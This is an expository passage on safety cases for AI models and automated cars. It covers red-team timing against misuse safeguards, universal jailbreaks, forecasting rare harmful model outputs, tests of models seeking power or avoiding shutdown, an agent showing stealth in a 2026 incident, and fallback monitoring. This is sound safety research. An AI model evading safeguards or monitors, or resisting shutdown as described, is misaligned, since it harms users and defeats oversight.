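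Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of 12 cybersecurity challenges set at the level of an experienced professional, and it passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. Passing that threshold used up one of the model's safety margins, and Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

*Safety Cases* anticipated this problem in 2024. It rated inability arguments as potentially strong for models with a wide safety margin, such as the early language model GPT-2, but weak for highly capable ones, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks, for example, would probably have some dangerous capabilities. Barrett and colleagues now expect the argument to stop being viable for the most capable systems. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a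 platform for sharing AI models.

They also argue that DeepMind's case was never a pure inability case, because it relied on oversight inside Google. A customer who buys access to Gemini doesn't get that oversight. A future version of the robotics company's case would drop the inability argument and rely on physical safety controls on the robots and checks of the agent's code.

### What replaces inability

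Once a model has the dangerous capability, developers can argue that oversight would prevent the harm or that the model would reliably avoid causing it. Safety frameworks are meant to trigger this change. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows external release only after the company has judged the model's capabilities acceptable against the critical levels. The framework describes its approach to misaligned models as exploratory, so it gives less guidance on scheming than on misuse.

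Anthropic has published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Like the developer, an outside reviewer can't try every input, but they can look for routes to harm that the developer left out. The reviewers of DeepMind's case did this with limited access to the company. A reviewer with more access could also check which tools and permissions a model has in practice.

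For misuse, developers can argue from the strength of their safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning suspicious users. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) start from a model that could meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm, so they can't argue from inability. They argue that most attackers would take too long to find a prompt that works, without claiming that every untested prompt will fail.

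To support this, experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, a group of people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers from the model. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes, then adds time for the accounts a real attacker would lose to bans. It compares the total with the time the model could save an attacker. If the unprotected model would save a novice ten weeks but getting past the safeguards takes twelve, the novice is better off without the model. If getting past them takes only two weeks, the novice still saves eight.

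The argument covers untested prompts only if the red team searches at least as well as the attackers would. Clymer and colleagues therefore require red team members to be more competent on average than novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and to have comparable resources and good incentives. It is plausible that a red team would search as well as a lone novice, but much less plausible that it would search as well as a well-funded group.

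Attackers can also share a universal jailbreak, an easily repeated way to rewrite any harmful request so that the model answers it. Later attackers then avoid most of the 12 weeks. The developer in the example therefore keeps the red team working after release, pays for reports of new jailbreaks and updates the safeguards every 24 hours. The developer must also be able to reduce a growing risk within a month, before it crosses the acceptable limit. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in, so a developer using their argument would need evidence of how quickly it can respond.

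## Extrapolating from measured risk to failures not yet seen

Two systems can both pass a safety test, whether a red-team exercise or a driving trial, even though one came much closer to failing. Suppose two cars each drive a million kilometres without a collision. One never needs more than half its braking power, while the other stops within a metre of the vehicle ahead 40 times. The exposure formula gives both cars the same bound because it counts only failures, although the near misses suggest that the second car is more likely to crash.

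Engineers can use the information that the formula ignores by recording how close each test came to failure. Close calls usually become rarer the closer they get to failure. If they do so in a regular pattern, engineers can extend the pattern past the closest call in their data to estimate the failure rate. A test record with no failures gives only an upper bound on that rate, and waiting for failures takes far more testing.

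### Extreme value theory on the road

The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the rarest and largest values. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) explains it with the example of coastal barriers. Engineers may have ten years of sea-level records for a barrier that has to last a hundred years, so they need to estimate a level higher than any they have seen.

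Suppose the sea rises above 2 metres on ten days a year, above 2.5 metres on one day a year and above 3 metres on one day in ten years. Each additional half-metre makes the level ten times as rare, so the sea should rise above 3.5 metres about once in a hundred years, although nobody has recorded such a level.

Real data are less tidy, so engineers fit a curve. In one common method, called peaks over threshold, they discard everything below a high threshold u and fit the remaining values to

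P(X > x) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how spread out the high values are, and ξ describes how quickly even higher values become rare. When ξ is close to zero, the formula gives the constant ratio in the example. A negative ξ means the sea level has an upper limit, and a positive ξ means extreme levels are more common than they would be with a constant ratio.

The highest values of many quantities approximately follow this formula, much as averages tend towards a bell curve. Engineers therefore don't need to know how ordinary values behave, but they have to choose the threshold above which a value counts as high. Ordinary values distort the fit if the threshold is too low, and too few values remain to fit the formula if it is too high.

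For cars, engineers replace the sea level with a measure of how close the car is to a collision. A simple one is time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is shrinking. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses the negative of this measure, so that higher values are more dangerous and a crash corresponds to zero.

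Åsljung found that extrapolation worked better with a measure of how close the car is to the point where it can no longer avoid a collision. If a car is 5 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is still half a second. But the car would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared to avoid hitting the one ahead. If its brakes can slow it at only 8, braking can no longer prevent the collision.

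Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017), in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, tried the method on a 250,000 km field test with human drivers. The rate of rear-end collisions they estimated from near-collisions was reasonable compared with crash statistics, but it depended on how they fitted the curve. When they used only a few of the most extreme events, the drivers appeared significantly safer than average, which Åsljung attributes to their training as test drivers. That may be right, but nobody knew these drivers' true collision rate, so comparing the estimates with crash statistics can't establish which fit was better.

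Other tests of the method have also had mixed results. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes a study of lane-change crashes on freeways in which the predicted number of crashes differed considerably from the actual number. More recently, in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) used several criteria to choose the threshold and estimated the average time between failures, with confidence intervals, from Volvo field data. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that Anis and colleagues have used sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

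### When crashes and near misses have different causes

The main weakness of this approach is that near misses may not have the same causes as crashes. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) describes a long dispute between researchers who think a near miss becomes a crash if nobody takes evasive action and those who think the two are separate kinds of event. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. It concludes that such measures are reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for calculating absolute risk.

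*From Lagging to Leading* (2026) cites two conditions that Guo and colleagues proposed for using near-crashes as a substitute for crashes in research on distracted drivers. The two must have similar causal mechanisms, and their frequencies must be strongly correlated. An automated car can easily fail the first condition. Suppose that its near-crashes all happen because it brakes slightly late when another car cuts in. Engineers can extrapolate from these to crashes after cut-ins, but not to a crash in which the camera misses a white lorry in low sun and the car doesn't brake at all. The car could have very few near-crashes before a crash of that kind.

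The San Antonio flood is a similar case. Measuring the distance to other vehicles would have given Waymo no information about it, however many miles the company had recorded. Engineers could measure the depth of the water whenever a car drove through some, and extrapolate from that, but only if they had already thought of water as a hazard.

### Forecasting rare replies from a language model

For language models, evaluators have a better measure of closeness to failure. A model generates its words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The elicitation probability is the chance that one fixed query produces a given behaviour. This is the chance of the failure itself, so evaluators have less reason to worry about a difference in causes than when they use short gaps between cars to predict crashes.

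Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to predict how a model would behave over many more queries than they had tested. Most of the team worked at Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each one into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to how rare it is.
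4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The score rises with the probability but has no upper limit, so extending the line never produces a probability above 1. If a fraction 1/n of queries have at least a given score, the line is

log(1/n) = a × score + b

where a and b come from the fit. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a line like this among the highest scores, even if the rest follow no simple pattern.

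In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000, and the tenth-highest is 1 in 100 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, the line is fitted to only these two points.

| Rarity of the query | Elicitation probability | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00000001 | −2.91 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | −2.22 | Measured |
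| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | −0.83 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by about 0.69. If the developer had collected one reply to each test query, the chance of seeing a harmful one would have been about 0.01%. But the worst of 100,000 queries in use would have a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply. Other high-scoring queries add to the risk, so the chance of at least one harmful reply would be roughly one in three.

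The forecast is also sensitive to the highest test results. If the highest probability had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would fall from 10% to about 1%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

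In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues looked for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries. They used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger samples, then compared the forecasts with the actual values.

When extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts across all the sample sizes tested were that close. The average error for the worst query was a factor of about 50, so some of those forecasts must have been very inaccurate. A safety case could use such a forecast to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred, but not to show that a risk is just below a limit.

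The direction of the error also matters, because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The baseline relies mostly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

The difference was larger when they forecast how many queries would exceed an elicitation probability that almost no test query had reached. On average, their method was off by a factor of about six or seven, and the baseline by a factor of between about 2,000 and 11,000.

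The team also tested whether a deploying company's instructions would lead a model to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst case. But the tests used artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model might behave differently when it can act freely.

In all these experiments, the test queries and the simulated deployment queries came from the same distribution, so the forecasts accounted for a larger number of queries but not for a change in the kind of queries. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could match their test queries to deployment by sampling past use or running a small trial, but they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

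The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times as large as the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this should work because it requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. They have not tested it, and in a related experiment their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, with the error growing as they forecast further ahead.

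### Measuring very small probabilities

The method needs accurate elicitation probabilities, which are hard to obtain when they are very small. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by looking for one fixed sentence or keyword per substance, whose probability they could compute from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word. But a harmful answer can take countless forms, so to measure the chance of getting any harmful answer, evaluators have to collect replies and judge each one.

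Testing a model with only a few replies per query can miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions without using any tricks to get around refusals. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, using its most likely words, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times with random variation. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that models with similar scores on a brief test could have substantially different failure rates when asked the same questions repeatedly.

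Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with importance sampling. They make a deliberately unsafe version of the model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. This version gives harmful answers much more often. They then correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer:

weight = chance of the answer from the original model / chance of the answer from the unsafe model

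For example, suppose the unsafe version gives 50 harmful answers in 500 samples, and each is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001, and the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

The method can estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a model available only through a company's website. It also relies on an automated judge, which can make mistakes. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would occur only about once in that many samples, so the check is weak for the rarest answers.

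Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead. They start many replies to the same prompt, pause them at intervals and group them by how likely they seem to become harmful. They copy replies in small groups that seem more likely to become harmful and drop some from large, ordinary groups. Each reply carries a weight, which they adjust so that each group keeps its share of the total probability. If ten unfinished replies together represent 1% of the probability and are copied to make 500, each copy has a weight of 0.00002.

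This method needs no unsafe model or extra training, and its estimates are correct on average however the program forms the groups. Good groups make the estimates much less variable, but the best versions formed them using the model's internal activations, which requires access to the model. Evaluators can reuse the samples if they later widen their definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition in one test, the errors of two other methods rose to about 60%, while those of the best weighted-ensemble versions stayed at 1% or 2%.

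A single run can still give a badly wrong estimate. In one story-writing test, the true probability was about 1.24 in 100,000. One version's estimates averaged within 1% of that over 40 runs, but their standard deviation was larger than the true probability.

Multilevel splitting lets evaluators estimate much smaller probabilities by dividing a rare event into more common steps. If an event requires nine steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened, its probability is 1 in a billion. Evaluators can estimate each chance from a modest number of samples and multiply the estimates.

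Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate how likely a model is to produce a chosen word or piece of a word. Because text can't be changed gradually, they work with the model's activations instead. They keep the activations that come closest to producing the chosen output, make slightly altered copies of them, and repeat the process until the model produces it. They tested the method on probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

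These results are far from enough to support a safety case for a frontier model. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings. The method needs a statistical description of the model's usual activations, and the estimate will be wrong if that description is wrong. It may also find activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a basis for certifying a model.

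### Why an estimate of zero is dangerous

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that if an event is rare enough, ordinary sampling will almost certainly estimate its probability as zero. A developer who takes that estimate literally will predict no harmful answers for any number of users, even if a billion replies would contain thousands of them.

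The exposure formula avoids this mistake because it gives only an upper bound. An estimate of zero from a more sophisticated method is easier to misread because the method is supposed to find rare events. For one request about illegal goods, Liu and colleagues found harmful answers in 0.25% of ordinary samples, but a rival method that steers the model towards the rare event, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, gave an estimate of zero in all five runs.

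An estimator can be correct on average and still return zero most of the time. When Liu and colleagues formed the groups at random, about 91% of runs returned zero, and the few others had to be far too high to compensate. A query with an estimate of zero also can't help determine the line used for forecasts, even if its true probability is among the highest, because the score −log(−log p) has no finite value when p is zero.

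Parulekar and Liu propose a way to grade methods that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty and lets evaluators decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their own method often did best when both errors counted equally, but another method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates counted for more. A developer might sensibly prefer that other method when the harm would be catastrophic.

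### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Even an accurate elicitation probability applies only to the exact words of the query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safeguards. Rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for one model was zero with the original wording, but one rewording had a 14% chance of producing a harmful answer.

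Extreme value theory can cover such variation if the test includes enough of it. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the reworded questions to reliably predict the worst risk among the other 70%. They appear to have divided the questions at random. If so, nearly every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words.

Extrapolation can therefore support claims about rare outcomes of familiar inputs, such as an unusual reply to an ordinary question or a rare wording that gets a harmful answer when most don't. It can't support claims about unfamiliar inputs. If every test query is in plain English, the ten highest scores can't be used to predict how the model will respond to a request in Morse code. Testing more queries of the same kind would make the forecast more precise, but it still wouldn't apply to Morse code.

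## Fallback behaviour and monitoring after release

Two other arguments are based on the assumption that there will always be situations nobody has listed or tested. One is that a system needn't handle every situation if it detects the ones it can't handle and does something safe instead. The other is that a company can release a system in small steps, monitor it closely and correct it before the remaining hazards do much harm.

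### Stopping instead of coping

A fallback is what a system does when it can't handle a situation. It might stop, pull over, refuse or ask a person for help. An automated car's fallback normally ends in a minimal risk condition. The standard SAE J3016 defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). A Level 3 car can hand over to a person, but a Level 4 car has to reach this condition by itself.

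A single fallback response can cover many situations. A car that can't tell a carnival float from a collapsed crane can still treat either as an unidentified obstacle and stop. However, the argument works only if the system detects the problem, the fallback is safe at that place and time, and help is available when the car can't continue alone.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a car might need its fallback, including power failure, flash ice, flooding and combinations of events "beyond imagination". Engineers can write a rule for ice or a power failure, but to handle events they haven't imagined, they need a way to detect that a situation is unfamiliar.

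Engineers can use the software's own confidence to decide when to trigger a fallback. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes confidence measures for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning the car's path. Engineers can also measure how far an input lies from the training data, or run several models and look for disagreement. All these methods can miss a stopped white lorry in low sun, because the camera image may look like an ordinary empty road.

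A more sensitive detector would miss less but cause more needless stops. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week, roughly what Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026). If its cars meet something they can't handle once per 100,000 miles and detect nine out of ten such situations, the fleet will make 36 justified stops a week and miss four. With one false alarm per 1,000 miles, it will also make 4,000 needless stops, each with some risk.

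The system must also act on what it detects, which the car in the San Antonio flood didn't do.

Kröger and Brettin examined five of their reasons in brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. In most cases, the car could safely start its fallback and reach a minimal risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or in conditions it was not designed for. They asked yes-or-no questions and did not estimate probabilities, so the results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

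### When a stopped car is still dangerous

A minimal risk condition has the lowest risk available, which may still be too high. A car that stops in a motorway lane, for example, could be hit from behind by fast traffic. Moving it to the hard shoulder could help, but Kröger and Brettin point out that a faulty car might swerve into another lane on the way.

Even the simplest fallback needs testing. Some of Brettin's team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe under their assumptions.

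Stopping can also cause harm without a collision. Tandon and colleagues describe how several automated cars pulled over as a precaution during severe weather in Austin in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. A shared cause can stop many cars at once, as a power cut did in San Francisco. A car can also injure someone while pulling over, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in the same city.

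Kröger and Brettin suggest limiting the operational design domain to places where the fallback would leave the car at an acceptable risk. This is a good proposal because engineers can survey a road for stopping places before any car uses it. But the limit would probably exclude some roads on which the car drives well, and a surveyed stopping place may still be occupied or flooded when a car needs it.

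### Help from a remote operator

A car that has stopped safely may still need help to leave. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice while its own system continues to drive. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

Waymo's cars request advice from remote agents, which the cars' software can accept or reject. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo denied ever driving its robotaxis remotely on US roads.

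Seventy agents may be enough on an ordinary day, but if 300 cars ask for help at once and each request takes an agent three minutes, the last cars will wait 12 minutes even if all 70 agents are free at the start. To judge whether help is available, an assessor needs to know how often cars ask for it, both normally and in emergencies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on replies from seven companies, says that none would disclose how often its staff intervene.

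Remote agents can also give wrong advice. The companies told Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but his report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A safety argument fails if it assumes that the car always rejects unsafe advice. Kröger and Brettin also expect operators to make mistakes, because after a long quiet period an operator may suddenly have to understand a complicated problem through the car's own sensors.

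Remote help can take a car somewhere its fallback doesn't work. In an example from Brettin and colleagues, a car reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the automated system may be unable to stop the car safely because it was never designed for the site. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) treats remote monitoring as mandatory when an assistant directs a car into such an area, but monitoring won't help after the connection is lost. Brettin and colleagues would allow remote operation only where the car can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition without the operator. They suggest that a separate onboard system could bring the car to that condition.

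### Refusal by a language model

A language model can refuse a request, ask what the user means or pass the conversation to a person. Stopping is usually safer for a chatbot than for a car, which may be hit from behind. Refusal can still cause harm, for example when someone needs urgent medical information.

Stopping safely is harder when the model works as an agent. If it stops halfway through moving a company's customer records, some records may be in the old system and some in the new. Engineers can reduce this danger by making each step reversible or by requiring approval before the first change.

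The main weakness of fallback behaviour is that the system must recognise when to use it. The system that gave bomb-making instructions in Morse code was able to refuse, but it didn't treat the request as one it should refuse. Asking the user for clarification doesn't help if the user is the attacker. A separate monitor can check the model's answers, but it may miss the same unfamiliar case if it was trained on examples similar to the model's.

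### Monitoring under ISO 21448 and UL 4600

If a company can't rely on its system to detect every problem, it can look for the rest while the system is in use. ISO added clause 13, on the operation phase, to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the clause requires a company to define its monitoring process before release. The company may have to reconsider the risk if it discovers a new hazard or triggering condition, or if an assumption about traffic rules or the environment changes. Betschinske and colleagues note that the company also checks whether its estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. Problems found in use then go back through the analysis, redesign and testing described in the earlier clauses.

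An on-board recorder in a highly automated car may have to capture emergency reactions, unexpected driver takeovers and events that end in a minimal risk condition. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which describes the framework behind BMW's Level 3 system, gives an example in which a team works around the clock to analyse every fallback manoeuvre in the fleet. If unexpected incidents cluster on a stretch of road, predefined criteria determine when the company must immediately shut the system down there.

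Each fallback can show engineers a situation that the car couldn't handle. But if the car doesn't detect a problem, there may be no fallback. So engineers also need evidence that doesn't depend on what the car detects, such as crash reports, complaints from emergency services and samples of ordinary driving.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, links monitoring to the safety case by requiring safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. For the claim that a car doesn't enter deep water, a lagging indicator could count the cars that did. A leading indicator could count how often cars detect water, slow down and then continue. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), the standard doesn't allow a company to rely on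 lagging indicators alone.

If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim it tracks no longer holds and the company has to respond. It might reduce the cars' speed, close an area to them or ground the fleet. A normal reading is weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the claim can be false while the indicator looks normal. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) adds that in a purely qualitative safety case, an indicator can refute a claim or leave it unchanged, but can't directly express how much a long good record should raise confidence in the claim.

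Ratiu and colleagues list 11 ways in which the argument from indicators could fail. For example, the chosen indicators may miss a hazard, or a warning may come too late for anyone to act on it. They also propose monitoring the indicators themselves, which is a useful check but works only after a serious loss. If none of the lower-level indicators gave a warning before the loss, the company knows that its set was inadequate.

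### Positive trust balance

Monitoring can also be part of the case for releasing a car. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, start from the common goal of making automated cars safer than human drivers. A company can't establish this with high confidence before release, so Koopman and Wagner propose that the company should have good reason to expect acceptable safety before releasing the car, then use field data to reduce the uncertainty. Their case has four parts: as much testing as is reasonably practicable, engineering rigour, feedback from use and a strong safety culture.

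Uncertainty remains because even extensive driving data can miss rare hazards. In one example, a developer has 100 million miles of recorded driving and 10 million miles of road tests. A hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If there were 100 such hazards, about 37 would be missing from the recordings on average, and together those would occur about once every 2.7 million miles.

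Koopman and Wagner say that plans for later updates don't excuse poor initial quality. They also say that companies should respond to near misses and not wait for several fatal crashes before acting. Before running even a small pilot, a company needs to make the case that the car is safe enough for it. The argument also depends on the company's safety culture, because the company has to keep looking for signs of danger and act on them even when that is expensive. This culture is the hardest part to verify from outside.

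### How fleet size affects discovery and harm

Suppose a car meets an unknown hazard on average once every ten million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, covers 20,000 miles a day and will take about 500 days on average to meet it, while a fleet of 4,000 cars will take about 12.5 days. The 200-mile assumption is realistic, since Waymo's February figures work out at about 190 miles per car per day.

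The larger fleet also meets the hazard more often while engineers work on a correction. The last column applies if the correction takes 30 days after the first encounter and all the cars keep driving until then.

| Cars | Average time to first encounter | Further encounters before correction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 days | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 50 days | 0.6 |
| 4,000 | 12.5 days | 2.4 |

Growth therefore speeds up both discovery and harm. Staged release, in which a company expands only after each smaller stage has gone well, limits the harm from hazards common enough to appear early, but is less effective against rare ones. A pilot with 100 cars lasting 90 days has only about a 16% chance of encountering this hazard, so a good result is weak evidence that the hazard is absent.

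Fast discovery also depends on recognising near misses. If only one encounter in 100 causes a crash and the company notices only crashes, the fleet of 4,000 will take about 1,250 days to discover the hazard instead of 12.5. If the company notices the first encounter and keeps its cars away from the hazard within a day, it can expect only about 0.08 further encounters and probably no crash. This best case requires engineers to identify what went wrong quickly enough to know which roads or conditions to avoid. The restriction or software change must also work, and Waymo's school-bus and freeway recalls tested this.

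Language models can reach far more users in a single step. Suppose one query in ten million produces a dangerous answer. A trial with 1,000 users sending ten queries a day each would produce one about every 1,000 days on average. With 100 million such users, there would be about 100 a day. A developer that hosts the model can correct it for everyone at once, but only after noticing the dangerous answers, and users who wanted them are unlikely to report them.

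### Who bears the risk of discovery

The main objection to learning from use is that it exposes the public to hazards the company hasn't found. Unlike passengers, who choose to ride in a driverless car, pedestrians and patients waiting for an ambulance haven't agreed to the risk. Other people may be injured while the company gets the revenue and the data.

One reply is that delay also leads to deaths if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a billion miles of driving causes about 11 deaths. If the cars were twice as safe, delaying a billion miles of their use would lead to about five more deaths. If they were twice as dangerous, releasing them would cause about 11 additional deaths over the same distance.

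The right calculation depends on how safe the cars are, which is uncertain at release. Koopman and Wagner note that Kalra and Groves assumed this was known in their 2017 RAND study of the effects of delaying release. Without that knowledge, the reply is strongest for a small pilot. A hundred cars would drive about 7.3 million miles in a year, and even at twice the human death rate, the expected number of additional deaths would be about 0.08. Thousands of cars could do much more harm, so the company needs strong evidence from the earlier stages that its cars are safer than human drivers. Even then, fewer total deaths wouldn't settle whether it was fair to impose the risk on people who hadn't agreed to it.

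## Do new kinds of situation run out?

A company that corrects its cars as it learns from use, or adds each new scenario to a catalogue, is relying on new hazards appearing less often over time. Critics reply that road hazards may have a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of kinds, each too rare to matter much by itself, may together cause much of the risk. Koopman and Wagner warned that such a tail could make it too expensive to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3 of ISO 21448), even if all the evidence about known hazards looked good.

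### Two worlds with the same risk

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once per 100,000 miles. Ten hazards might cause all of these mistakes, or 100,000 hazards might. In either case, the company drives ten million miles and repairs every hazard it finds.

| | Ten hazards | 100,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between encounters with each hazard | 1 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Mistakes in ten million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
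| Different hazards found | 10 | About 100 |
| Mistakes after the repairs | Almost none | One per 100,100 miles |

With ten hazards, the car meets each about ten times and has less than a 0.1% chance of missing any. With 100,000 hazards, nearly every mistake has a different cause, and fixing 100 causes removes 0.1% of the risk. To halve the risk in this second case, the company would have to drive about 6.9 billion miles, which would take 33 years at four million miles a week.

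Koopman (2018) made this comparison with larger numbers in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. In the heavy-tailed example, a billion miles of testing and repair lengthened the average distance between unsafe surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

Real roads probably have both common and rare hazards. If five common hazards cause half of the mistakes and 50,000 rare ones cause the rest, the first ten million miles of testing and repair will halve the risk. The next ten million will reduce it by only about another 0.1%. Rapid early improvement is therefore poor evidence that it will continue.

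### Estimating the unseen share

A company can't count the hazards it has yet to meet, but it can count how often the known ones repeat. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to use such counts while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Their estimate is

unseen share ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

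If a company has recorded 10,000 scenarios, and 120 kinds appear exactly once, then an estimated 120 / 10,000, or about 1.2%, of future scenarios will be of a kind that isn't in the record.

This works because a scenario removed from the record would be new to the rest only if its kind had appeared exactly once. That is true of 120 of the 10,000 scenarios, so the next scenario should have about a 1.2% chance of being a new kind.

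The estimate is very different in the two imaginary worlds. With ten hazards, probably none would cause exactly one of the 100 mistakes, so the estimated unseen share would be about zero. With 100,000 hazards, almost every mistake would have a cause seen only once, so the estimate would be close to 100%.

However, the estimate doesn't show how many kinds are missing. The unseen 1.2% might consist of 120 kinds that each make up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, or 12,000 kinds that each make up one in a million. Another 50,000 observations would reveal more than 99% of the 120 kinds but only about 5% of the 12,000.

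The number of kinds seen exactly twice helps to distinguish these cases. Ecologists, who have the same problem with undiscovered species, use it in a formula called Chao's estimator:

minimum number of unseen kinds ≈ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice)

If 60 kinds appear twice, at least about 120 are missing. If only one does, the figure is 7,200.

The Good-Turing estimate is also imprecise when the unseen share is very small. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI systems discover new knowledge, states that standard bounds on the estimate's error shrink with the square root of the number of observations. For 10,000 observations, the bound is roughly one percentage point, so even an estimate of zero can't show that the unseen share is below one in a million.

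### When to stop collecting scenarios

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, proposed a rule for deciding when a catalogue of driving scenarios is complete enough. They based it on the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random picture cards a collector must buy to get the full set.

Engineers start with the known scenario types and how often each occurs. They add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen frequency, then simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has appeared. They repeat the simulation many times and find how many draws were enough in, say, 99% of the runs. If their real data contain more scenarios than that, an undiscovered type with the chosen frequency would almost certainly have appeared.

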